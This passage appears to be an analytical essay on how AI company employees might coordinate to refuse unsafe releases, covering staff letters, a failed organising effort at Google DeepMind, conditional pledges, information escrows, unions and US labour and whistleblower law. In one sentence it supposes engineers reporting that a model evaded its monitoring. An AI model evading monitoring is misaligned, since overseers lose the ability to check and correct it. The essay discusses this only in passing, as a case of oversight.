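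The threat was a non-binding signal and the most successful one in this history, but it worked under unusually easy conditions. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, so an employee who left alone would have lost little. In the example of the two engineers, each has to be 60 per cent sure of the other because she loses 3 if she refuses alone. If she lost only 0.5, she would need to be just 20 per cent sure. The staff also stood to lose money if the company fell apart, so for most of them conscience and self-interest both favoured making the threat.

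Once most of the company had signed, the risk of standing out also shifted to those who hadn't, and Altman could find out who they were if he came back. Some employees may have signed for that reason. The number of signatures grew over the day, much as the crowd of rioters does in Granovetter's model, but it would also have grown if people had simply opened the letter at different times.

Nobody knows how many of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave would have done so, because the board gave in before they had to. In Hong Kong, far fewer students marched than had planned to. Even if a much smaller share of OpenAI's employees had failed to follow through, the company would have kept a good part of its staff.

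The letter did not defend a safety objection, and it may have weakened a check on the chief executive, since a board is one of the few bodies that can overrule him about a release. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, had raised alarms about the risks of powerful AI. But the directors cited a lack of candour as their reason, and no particular deployment was at stake, so it would be wrong to say that staff overrode a safety decision. The episode does show that the people who build these systems can coordinate within days when they have jobs to go to elsewhere.

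### Signing without a name

Seven months later, a much smaller group tried to make dissent safer. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to support "a culture of open criticism" and to give employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name, as did one current and one former Google DeepMind employee. Several current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo, one of the organisers.

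Anonymity protected these signers from Altman but made their support less useful to colleagues, who couldn't ask them what they would do if a manager told them to approve a system they thought was unsafe.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI had promised to drop its non-disparagement terms the month before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change.

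Kokotajlo also described a company bypassing a safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models before release. He said he was told that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. By his account, the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out about the tests. Microsoft denied this and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. If Kokotajlo was right, the tests began before anyone on the board had a chance to refuse approval.

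He had first objected directly to Altman, telling him in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024. He did not describe refusing a task at any point from his objection through his resignation to the open letter.

### The Pentagon's demands

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to lift its bans on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could drive away customers among military contractors. Anthropic refused. That Friday, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

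Google and OpenAI staff responded with a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their leaders to hold out as Anthropic had. It warned that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. This is the divide-and-conquer tactic applied to companies instead of responders, and the letter tried to counter it by letting each side know where the other stood. But the staff could speak only for themselves, so a Google executive who read the letter learned what OpenAI's employees wanted but still had to guess whether OpenAI's executives would listen to them.

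In March, staff from both companies also signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Pentagon officials reportedly hesitated to rely on Google, partly because of the brief and partly because they remembered Maven, and worried that the company might agree to a contract and then back out. A statement by employees can therefore affect an outcome even if nobody refuses to work, by making their employer look like an unreliable supplier.

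In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing classified work. Google responded that it was "proud" to support national security, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*.

### An attempt to organise at Google DeepMind

A research scientist at Google DeepMind spent the first four months of 2026 trying to prevent that deal, and resigned when he failed. His account is a rare record of a failed attempt, but it is one-sided. He describes private conversations only in outline and admits that readers can't check them.

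The scientist first estimated how many people would have to refuse. He thought Google would not much care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but might change its mind if ten people it could hardly replace did. Then he decided that one would be enough. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. If Dean told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he could not stay under such a deal, the scientist expected Pichai to give in.

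He avoided building a larger coalition because he thought Google could buy it off. If several senior researchers agreed to leave together, Google could offer the most senior of them bonuses of, say, $15 million to stay. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and conclude that leaving alone would achieve nothing. He had independently identified why the leaders in Cason and Mui's study pay one responder to acquiesce. A plan that needs only one person is harder to split, but it fails if that person refuses.

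He still collected signals of support for Dean. In February he posted in an internal discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He noted who they were and approached them privately about a petition to Dean, which about 250 people signed within a day or two. Several senior employees also indicated privately that they would take a firm stand if Dean did. These were non-binding signals of the kind studied in the collective resistance game, and each depended on someone else acting first.

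Dean met the scientist for lunch in March. The scientist had drafted 25 pages of contract terms and proposed that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told the scientist to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. They passed him on to people who liked the draft but said he wouldn't hear back for months, and the deal was made before he did.

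Other people he asked also did little. At a conference in Paris, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, said on stage that his association would try to poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. According to the scientist who had asked for help, neither the poll nor the statement ever appeared. Nearly everyone he asked to do more than sign something declined.

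Fewer employees seem to take part as the personal consequences of an action grow. About 250 people signed the petition, which the organisers meant to keep inside the company. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed the public court brief, eight of them recruited by an employee who later resigned over the deal. He knew of one other person who resigned over it. These figures don't measure exactly how willingness falls as the consequences grow, because he asked different people for different things and the brief was prepared in a hurry. But they suggest that 250 signatures are poor evidence that 250 people would be willing to refuse.

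It is unclear who let the scientist down, or whether anyone did. He infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because the contract contained no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. But Dean may have argued against the deal in private and lost, and he was the only senior Google executive who had publicly backed Anthropic in court. The scientist may also have overestimated how much one resignation could influence a company under pressure from its own government.

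Leaders can also reassure staff without committing themselves to anything. Senior managers repeatedly told the scientist that Google would not sign a deal allowing all lawful uses, and they may well have believed it. He learned of the deal late at night from a group chat on Signal. An employee who hears such assurances has less reason to ask colleagues what they would do if the assurances turned out to be false, and by the time she finds out, the contract is signed.

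Belfield quotes Hassabis telling an interviewer that AI researchers should "vote with their feet". Hassabis reasoned that demand for researchers exceeded supply, so each had a lot of power. At his own company in 2026, even employees who agreed with one another found that power hard to use.

### A petition that the companies welcomed

"Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. It drew more support than any of the 2026 petitions at Google and required less of its signers. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed when Axios reported on it in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and the number later passed 1,300. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 people at OpenAI signed.

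OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and in June, before the petition came out, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause development. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer, and their signatures are little evidence of whether they would defy Altman. Signing also carried little risk. Wang, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had coined the term "pacing", but 394 people at the company signed, so the petition alone can hardly explain why OpenAI chose those three.

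The signers said that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. If that is right, promises between companies won't help, because each would gain by breaking its own, and the signers were right to ask for something enforceable. But perhaps each company would prefer to slow down if it could be sure that the others would too. The situation would then be a stag hunt, in which a believable statement might be enough. A company's endorsement of the petition wouldn't show which description is correct, because a company in either position could endorse it without committing to slow down first.

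The petition may matter most to staff because it showed them what their colleagues thought. An engineer who thought that hardly anyone at OpenAI wanted to go slower could now see that hundreds did. In Kuran's terms, the petition narrowed the gap between private and public opinion, but on a question about governments, not on any particular release.

### Leaving, and agreeing with those who leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, put the chance that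 AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Neither Hubinger nor Marks left or said that he would refuse any particular work. Coxon had urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working quietly or to "call for different conditions". Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they saw a danger, which is useful to colleagues who wondered whether they were alone. But when people this senior state a serious worry and keep working, a junior colleague might conclude that this is the accepted response. Marks also said that one reason people stay is fear that less responsible competitors would get there first.

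Resignation can make collective refusal harder. Suppose three people on a release team of five would refuse, and three refusals would stop the launch. If one of the three resigns in protest a month earlier, her manager need only replace her with someone who will sign off, and the other two can no longer stop the launch. But she may do more good outside, where she can speak freely, and her departure may persuade another colleague to refuse. Coxon worked on training models, and nothing in Nolan's report suggests that any release depended on his approval.

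Sofia Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working at Google DeepMind the day after the Pentagon deal became public in April 2026, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She called it a personal sick-out. She seems to have acted alone, and her job was to help electricity grids route power more efficiently, so her absence withheld nothing the military contract needed. She resigned in October over the company's military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that speculative fears about AI played no part. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said afterwards.

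As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of staff at an AI company jointly refusing to deploy a system because they thought it unsafe. Several groups have discussed similar action. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes" in May, in which they would stop work that improves core products such as Gemini, and that organisers there want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* gave a hypothetical example of OpenAI researchers jointly refusing to build a model whose reasoning people could not easily monitor. The insiders who spoke to Mills that month described fears and debates.

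Such a refusal could have happened without becoming public. If four engineers privately told their manager they wouldn't approve a model, and he postponed it, the company would probably announce a delay for further testing. Companies do give other reasons for such decisions. When Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms in February 2026, it officially cited a lack of resources, but the decision reportedly followed an internal ethics review.

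### Why these cases can't show that signals cause refusal

Almost every attempt to organise, whether it succeeds or fails, begins with people telling one another what they think or intend. To learn whether these signals help, we would need to compare such attempts with similar situations in which people kept quiet, but those situations hardly ever become news.

Suppose 40 release teams object to a launch. In 20 of them, people tell one another whether they intend to refuse, and in the other 20 they don't. Two teams of each kind refuse, so telling one another made no difference. But a team that has talked leaves messages that can leak, and probably has a member willing to call a journalist. Outsiders might then hear about the two teams that talked and refused, but not the two that refused without talking or the 18 that talked and signed anyway. In every case they knew of, the team would have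 talked and then refused. The attempt at Google DeepMind is public only because the man who made it resigned and was willing to describe what happened.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system, including the dispute over Maven. Success was often partial or reversible, and it depended on several conditions at once, such as how visible the campaign was, whether the harm was easy to attribute, and how much those responsible stood to lose by giving way. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, which suits their aim of describing how disputes unfold but means the cases can't be used to estimate how often staff succeed.

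Google faced very different pressures in its two disputes over military work. In 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and Google withdrew. In 2026 about 600 signed the last letter, and Google went ahead with the deal. The smaller number of signatures may not explain the different outcome. By 2026 the government had shown that it would punish a company for refusing, several competitors had accepted comparable terms, and Google had already dropped its promise about weapons, so it might have signed the deal even if 3,000 employees had objected. It might also have left Maven if only 600 had objected, because the project had brought it bad publicity and it sells mainly to consumers, which Belfield thinks makes companies more sensitive to public opinion.

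Most of these cases are also weak evidence of whether employees would refuse. Google's leaders decided whether to renew a contract, and they could yield to a letter even if no one would have backed it with a refusal, or ignore one that many people would have. Only the cloud engineers refused. OpenAI's staff in 2023 were the only other group to make a threat, and they never had to carry it out. Even a rising count of signatures is weak evidence that early signers influenced later ones, because both may have read the same news.

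An organiser could test part of this fairly easily. She could invite several hundred colleagues to sign a petition, show a randomly chosen half of them how many had already signed, and compare how many in each half added their names. The Hong Kong experiment made a similar comparison for marching. If the petition included a promise to refuse a particular task, and the order later came, she could also see who kept the promise, provided that the two halves hadn't discussed the count with each other.

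## Pledges, anonymous collection and legal protection for refusal

A petition that includes a promise to refuse shows colleagues that they have support, but it also shows managers whom to dismiss, reassign or buy off. Hiding identities helped in the laboratory, where beneficiaries challenged leaders more often after Cason and Mui reshuffled the labels that had let leaders recognise them. At work, organisers could hide the names until enough people have signed, or leave them visible and rely on a union or the law to deter punishment.

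### A promise that depends on other promises

People who sign a conditional pledge promise to refuse only if enough others sign it too. An engineer who can't risk refusing alone can still sign, because her promise doesn't take effect until enough others have signed.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 forum post, proposes such a pledge for the whole industry. Each signer would stop work on more capable AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every leading laboratory signed, with both numbers left open. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The organisers would keep names confidential until enough people had signed at every laboratory. A website would show an unlabelled running total for each laboratory. Signers could withdraw, and should do so if they left their laboratory.

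Whether a pledge takes effect depends heavily on the number of signatures it requires. Suppose 100 people work on a model. Four would refuse to release it even if nobody joined them. Another eight would refuse in a group of at least 15, 28 more in a group of at least 30, and 12 more in a group of at least 60. The other 48 would never refuse. Without a pledge, the four refuse and nobody follows, much as in Granovetter's crowd. With a pledge, each person signs if she would refuse in a group of the required size.

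| Signatures required | People willing to sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | Fails by three |
| 30 | 40 | Takes effect with ten to spare |
| 40 | 40 | Takes effect only if every willing person signs |
| 41 | 40 | Fails by one |
| 60 | 52 | Fails by eight |

Asking for the right number of signatures turns four refusers into 40 without changing anyone's opinion of the model. But the number has to be between 30 and 40 to recruit anyone beyond the first four, and the organiser doesn't know her colleagues' thresholds. The forum post proposes surveying staff first, and adding random noise to the answers, as in the Bangladeshi factories, could make it safer for them to answer honestly.

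A pledge can also collapse after it takes effect, since nothing enforces it. Suppose the organiser asks for 30 signatures and gets all 40. If ten of the 28 people who wanted a group of 30 back out, the other 30 signers keep refusing. If an eleventh backs out, only 29 are left, so the other 17 who wanted a group of 30 go back to work. That leaves 12, too few for the eight who wanted 15, so they go back too and only the original four still refuse. The pledge therefore holds only if at least three-quarters of the signers keep their word. In Hong Kong, fewer than one in five of the students who planned to march can have done so. People may keep a conditional promise more often because they know that others have made it too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

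If the organiser publishes the names as soon as the thirtieth person signs, one broken promise could undo the pledge. Asking for 35 signatures is safer in this example. The pledge would still take effect if five willing people never got round to signing, and it would still hold if five signers later broke their promises.

The forum post's version is more likely to fail because every laboratory has to reach the required number of signatures. The post lists seven laboratories, two of them in China. If each had an 80 per cent chance of getting enough signatures, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would succeed is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. The condition exists because few researchers want to stop work while a rival carries on. But staff who face an override order at one company could make a pledge about that release alone, without needing signatures from other laboratories.

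A running total can help managers defeat a pledge. If they can guess which laboratory is theirs and see 27 signatures out of 30, they know they may need to win over only a few people. They can try to do this by announcing a bonus or a short delay, without learning who signed. The total may also be misleading if many signers do work that the launch doesn't need. Thirty people in other departments might be unable to stop a release that three of its five required approvers could block.

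### Holding the names in escrow

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) worked out how a third party could hold sensitive statements until enough people had made them. Their main example was sexual harassment. A victim deposits her complaint with an escrow agent, who forwards it to the authorities only after receiving a set number of complaints about the same person. Ayres and Unkovic compare her position to a stag hunt in which she doesn't know whether there are any other hunters. The escrow spares her from going first, because she can't tell whether someone else has already deposited a complaint.

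Separate deposits are also better evidence than a joint letter. If several students who don't know of one another describe the same behaviour, an investigator has less reason to suspect copying. Similarly, three engineers who independently report that a model evaded its monitoring are more convincing than three signatures under one engineer's account.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university to estimate how much an escrow might help, using guesses they had collected informally from professors and students. They assumed that 10 per cent of victims would make the first complaint openly. When two deposits were enough to release both, the escrow raised the chance that the university would investigate a harasser from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. However, nearly three-quarters of deposits were never matched, and the share rose to 97.1 per cent when three deposits were required. When they assumed that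 70 per cent of victims would complain openly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations, because some of those victims made a deposit instead and were never matched.

The percentages are weak evidence about a release team, because a simulated harasser had at most four victims, few of whom made deposits, whereas everybody on the team faces the same order and may know who else is worried. But an escrow could suppress open objections at a company too. An engineer who would have spoken up in a meeting might make a deposit instead, and the launch could go ahead with her objection still in escrow. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors complain openly at any time. For a launch, the escrow agent should also set a deadline and tell depositors if too few people have signed, while they still have time to object openly.

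The results of existing escrows depend heavily on whether people already agree. In 2004, 773 people at Yale University confidentially named their crushes before graduation, and the escrow matched 856 couples. In a similar scheme run by Nebraska's courts, litigants deposited 252 offers to settle lawsuits, and only one case settled. An escrow would help a team whose members privately share a worry, but it wouldn't persuade colleagues who think the release is safe.

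Some people might sign in bad faith. If three signatures release the names, a manager can have two loyal employees sign and wait for a genuine objector to become the third. Ayres and Unkovic foresee this tactic and want escrows to guard against it. A higher threshold is one safeguard, since a manager would need 29 accomplices to expose a single objector if the names came out at 30. But outsiders who sincerely want to stop the launch could do as much harm by signing. If ten of the 30 signers turn out not to work at the company, the other 20 have revealed themselves with fewer colleagues beside them than they were counting on.

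The agent therefore has to check that each signer is an employee. The forum post's author sees no risk-free way to do this, because a message to a work email address could alert the employer. An organiser could check people in person, but this is slow, and she would know all the names.

Whoever holds the names could leak them, or a court could order that person to hand them over. Ayres and Unkovic recommend an escrow service that is legally separate from the employer, and the employer should have no claim to the information deposited. An AI company's own ethics office would not qualify. Splitting the list between two holders, so that neither can read it alone, would reduce the risk from a careless or dishonest holder. It wouldn't protect messages on engineers' own phones, and OpenAI's investigators asked some staff to unlock theirs before the October dismissals.

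Names in escrow are also less informative than names colleagues can see. An engineer may care less about how many people have signed than about whether the colleague in line to lead the product has. In the collective resistance game, the beneficiary's message was the one that mattered.

### The case for a union

A union would try to make retaliation harmful to the company rather than hide people from it. Advocates of unions at AI companies argued in November 2026 that top AI researchers are so scarce that a company would rather negotiate with a dozen of them than lose them, whereas a café can break a union by replacing the organisers. For this reason, the advocates think the researchers don't need a formally recognised union. US law already gives some protection to two employees who act together over their working conditions. Even if researchers strike over something the law doesn't cover,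 the company will hesitate to dismiss people it can't replace, especially when the dismissals would make national news.

The argument is strongest for the few people who are hardest to replace, but a company also has the most reason to pay them to stay. The scientist who tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal expected this. A company may be less reluctant to lose the people who test its models than the people who build them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Researchers who need a work visa are in a weaker position than their skills suggest. According to the forum post, those on an H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

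If employees at one company strike, a rival may build what they refuse to build. One commenter on the forum post estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need the cooperation of staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The advocates propose that unions at different companies make deals. Suppose OpenAI orders its researchers to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise do it first. The researchers could ask a union at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried. If they said yes, OpenAI's executives would have less reason to hurry. This signal would not be binding, and each group would have to believe that the other could carry out a strike.

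Such deals may violate antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Advocates point out that the law treats agreements between workers more leniently. That leniency mainly protects bargaining over pay and conditions, and US courts have refused to extend it to unions that combine with employers to restrain a market. Two unions that decided which models their companies could build, with the chief executives' approval, would be taking a real legal risk. The advocates accept that their example may be close to illegal, but they expect a court case to take years and to bring useful publicity.

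Staff also disagree about the danger. In the example of 100 people, 48 would never refuse, and an official union would need to win a majority in a secret ballot. An informal group needs no majority, but it can't claim to speak for everyone. A union whose members owned shares might fight a safety decision that lowered the share price. OpenAI's staff, after all, used their collective power in 2023 to bring back Altman. Advocates suggest campaigning first against the automation of researchers' own jobs, to attract people who aren't worried about catastrophe. This would probably increase membership, but people who joined to protect their jobs may not risk them to stop a launch.

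### When AI can do the refusers' work

Automation could also remove the scarcity on which the argument rests. If a fraction *s* of the staff stop work and AI systems can do a fraction *a* of their work, the company loses about *s*(1 − *a*) of its output. If 30 of 100 equally productive researchers stop, the company loses 22.5 per cent of its output when AI can do a quarter of their work, but only 3 per cent when it can do nine-tenths. A commenter on the forum post suggested that progress might depend more on computing resources and data than on researchers. The author replied that a walkout would still slow the companies down, but agreed that the window might be closing. Advocates of unions think that researchers could start to become obsolete as soon as 2027.

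The law may give employees who refuse little protection. US employers may permanently replace people who strike for better pay or conditions. In *Automation as Retaliation*, Gantt, a law student, explains that no court has squarely decided whether employers may also permanently automate the strikers' jobs. Gantt argues that automation begun during a strike looks like punishment, so the employer should have to prove a legitimate business reason for it. Even if courts agreed, a company could automate the jobs before a strike.

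The effect of refusing to approve a release doesn't depend on how much work the refuser does. If a company's rules require signatures from five named people, an AI system can't take their place until someone changes the rules. Staff who expect to lose their bargaining power might therefore do better to use it to secure a lasting requirement for human approval than to stop any one launch. Managers could still appoint more compliant people to sign.

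### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". Employees have this right whether or not they belong to a union, according to *The Right to Strike*, an online guide by the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the Board's ruling that a company could not dismiss non-union workers for walking out because their workplace was too cold. Duff's *Labor Viscerality?* applies the same principle to staff who stopped work together for fear of catching COVID-19.

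These workers were protecting themselves, whereas engineers who strike because a model might harm the public are protecting other people. OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part One* doubts that the Act covers tech workers' action for moral aims, because such action is unrelated to their material interests as employees. An AI catastrophe would harm the engineers too, but a court would probably look for a danger that came from their jobs, not one they shared with everyone else. OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech Part Two* argues instead that employees should be free to decide whether the morality of the business matters enough to bargain over. That is an argument for reinterpreting or changing the law, so an engineer couldn't safely rely on it.

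Staff can get some safety demands protected under the Act by tying them to working conditions. A demand to fill vacancies on an overworked safety team, or to protect colleagues who raise concerns, is more likely to qualify than a demand to cancel a model. Even then, the people whose signatures matter most may have no protection, because the Act excludes supervisors and managers.

Legal protection also depends on how people refuse. According to the NLRB guide, the law doesn't protect a sit-down strike, in which employees stay at the workplace and refuse to work, or a plan to strike repeatedly for short periods. Refusing one task while doing the rest of the job is probably unprotected too, although it is the most precise way to withhold approval from a launch. Walking out is legally safer, but it halts work that nobody objects to. Strikers must take reasonable precautions against imminent damage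 to the employer's property, so an engineer in charge of a running system should hand it over or shut it down safely before she leaves.

Protected strikers can still lose their jobs for a time. An employer can't dismiss people for striking over pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements. Those who strike against an unfair labour practice, such as the dismissal of an organiser, are entitled to return even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. Staff could therefore have stronger legal protection when striking over a colleague's unlawful dismissal than over the launch she opposed.

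These protections also change with the Board's membership and how it interprets its own jurisdiction. In August 2023 the Board widened its definition of concerted activity, reversing a 2019 decision, according to OnLabor's *September 1, 2023* (2023). In early 2026 it dropped charges against the rocket company SpaceX after concluding that it had no jurisdiction, as OnLabor's *February 10, 2026* (2026) reports.

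### Reporting a danger and refusing to create one

Newer laws on AI deal with public danger directly, but they protect people who report it rather than those who refuse to work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with power over the matter inside the company. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law protects only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and that it's unclear how many people this includes. The law does not cover contractors, who do much of the safety testing.

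Under the text on FindLaw, once an employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule could help with the hardest part of proving retaliation. The state's fine is only $10,000, but LawAI notes that an employee can also sue for damages. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel to warn management about a danger without being named, but it can't help employees refuse together because her colleagues don't see the report.

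Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would extend protection to contractors and award double back pay to victims of retaliation. It would cover reports to regulators, Congress and superiors, as well as help with investigations. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the law and, unlike SB 53, also protects their relatives. LawAI considers covering relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

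None of these measures expressly allows an engineer to refuse an order, but an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. SB 53 leaves that section intact and makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore the safety framework it has published. An engineer told to approve a release in breach of that framework might therefore have a claim if she were fired for refusing. She would have no such claim if the framework allowed the release, however dangerous she thought the model was.

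In trucking, US law does protect refusal on grounds of public safety. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act lets commercial drivers refuse to operate a vehicle if driving it would break a federal safety rule. They may also refuse if they reasonably fear that the vehicle's hazardous condition will seriously injure them or members of the public. This second protection applies only if a reasonable person would see a real danger and the driver has first asked the employer to fix the problem.

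| US law | What it protects | Whose safety counts |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Acting together over working conditions | Mainly the employees' own |
| Surface Transportation Assistance Act | Refusing to drive, among other things | The driver's and the public's |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Reporting a breach of law, or refusing to take part in one | Depends on the law in question |
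| SB 53 | Reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law | The public's |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Reporting a danger or violation, or helping an investigation | The public's |

A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply. A mechanic can settle a dispute over a truck's brakes by inspecting them, but experts who have seen the same test results disagree about whether a model is dangerous. An engineer's refusal could also hold up a product with millions of users, while a driver's keeps one truck off the road. Legislators could make the rule easier to apply by protecting refusals based on something an outsider can check, such as a failed test or a skipped review.

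Legal protection would make collective refusal easier even if no court ever enforced it. In the example of the two engineers, a credible law that cut the loss from refusing alone from 3 to 1 would mean each needed to be only 33 per cent confident that the other would refuse, down from 60 per cent. But protection can also make refusals less persuasive, as it did reports in the Hamburg experiment.

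### Formal dissent and the case against a veto

Some organisations have a formal procedure for dissent, so that an engineer doesn't have to choose between silence and refusal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, looked at several US agencies for ideas that a government-run AI project could use. Some procedures only make sure that leaders hear the objection, while others, usually at agencies with technical disputes, try to resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who thinks that a plant is unsafe can submit a "differing professional opinion" to a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside her chain of command. A surrogate can present her case so that she stays anonymous, and she can appeal against the decision.

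Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and that retaliation has occasionally followed even though most agencies forbid it. Objections that people were too frightened to file are hard to count. Employees can hide their names by filing through a surrogate, but in a small team the details of the argument may still identify them.

A panel may also decide too late. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers in about half an hour. A panel that needed weeks would have finished after the accident, unless the launch had to wait for its decision. An AI company that wanted a panel to affect releases would have to suspend any disputed release until the panel decided. It could also tell the rest of the team how many objections were pending, without naming the objectors, so that people who shared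 the worry would know they weren't alone.

Stop-work authority is faster. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line when something looks wrong, and many construction and manufacturing firms let employees halt work that seems dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff immediately stop a training run if she suspects an extreme and imminent risk. She would then have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, it would go to the project's board a few hours later for a final decision.

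An employer has good reasons not to let staff stop a release permanently. Executives answer to a board and may have evidence that one team hasn't seen. Much of the harm from a delay falls on customers and patients, and the person who caused it may suffer none. Staff could use a veto to win a pay dispute or to impose their politics, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could sabotage a project by pretending to have a safety concern. A careful company whose staff can stop releases also falls behind a careless rival whose staff can't.

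Requiring several employees to object before a release is stopped also reduces false alarms. Suppose that each of 100 employees has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a safe release is dangerous. If any one of them can stop it, the chance of a mistaken veto is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If three must object, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. The second figure is too optimistic, because it assumes that people make their mistakes independently, and a single misleading test result could alarm half the team. Still, an employer that rejected an individual veto might agree to a collective one because it carries a lower risk of false alarms.

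A temporary halt avoids many of these objections. The board can lift it if the alarm is false, so a saboteur or a mistaken engineer causes a delay of only a few hours. If a company had one false alarm a month and each took six hours to resolve, it would lose three days a year.
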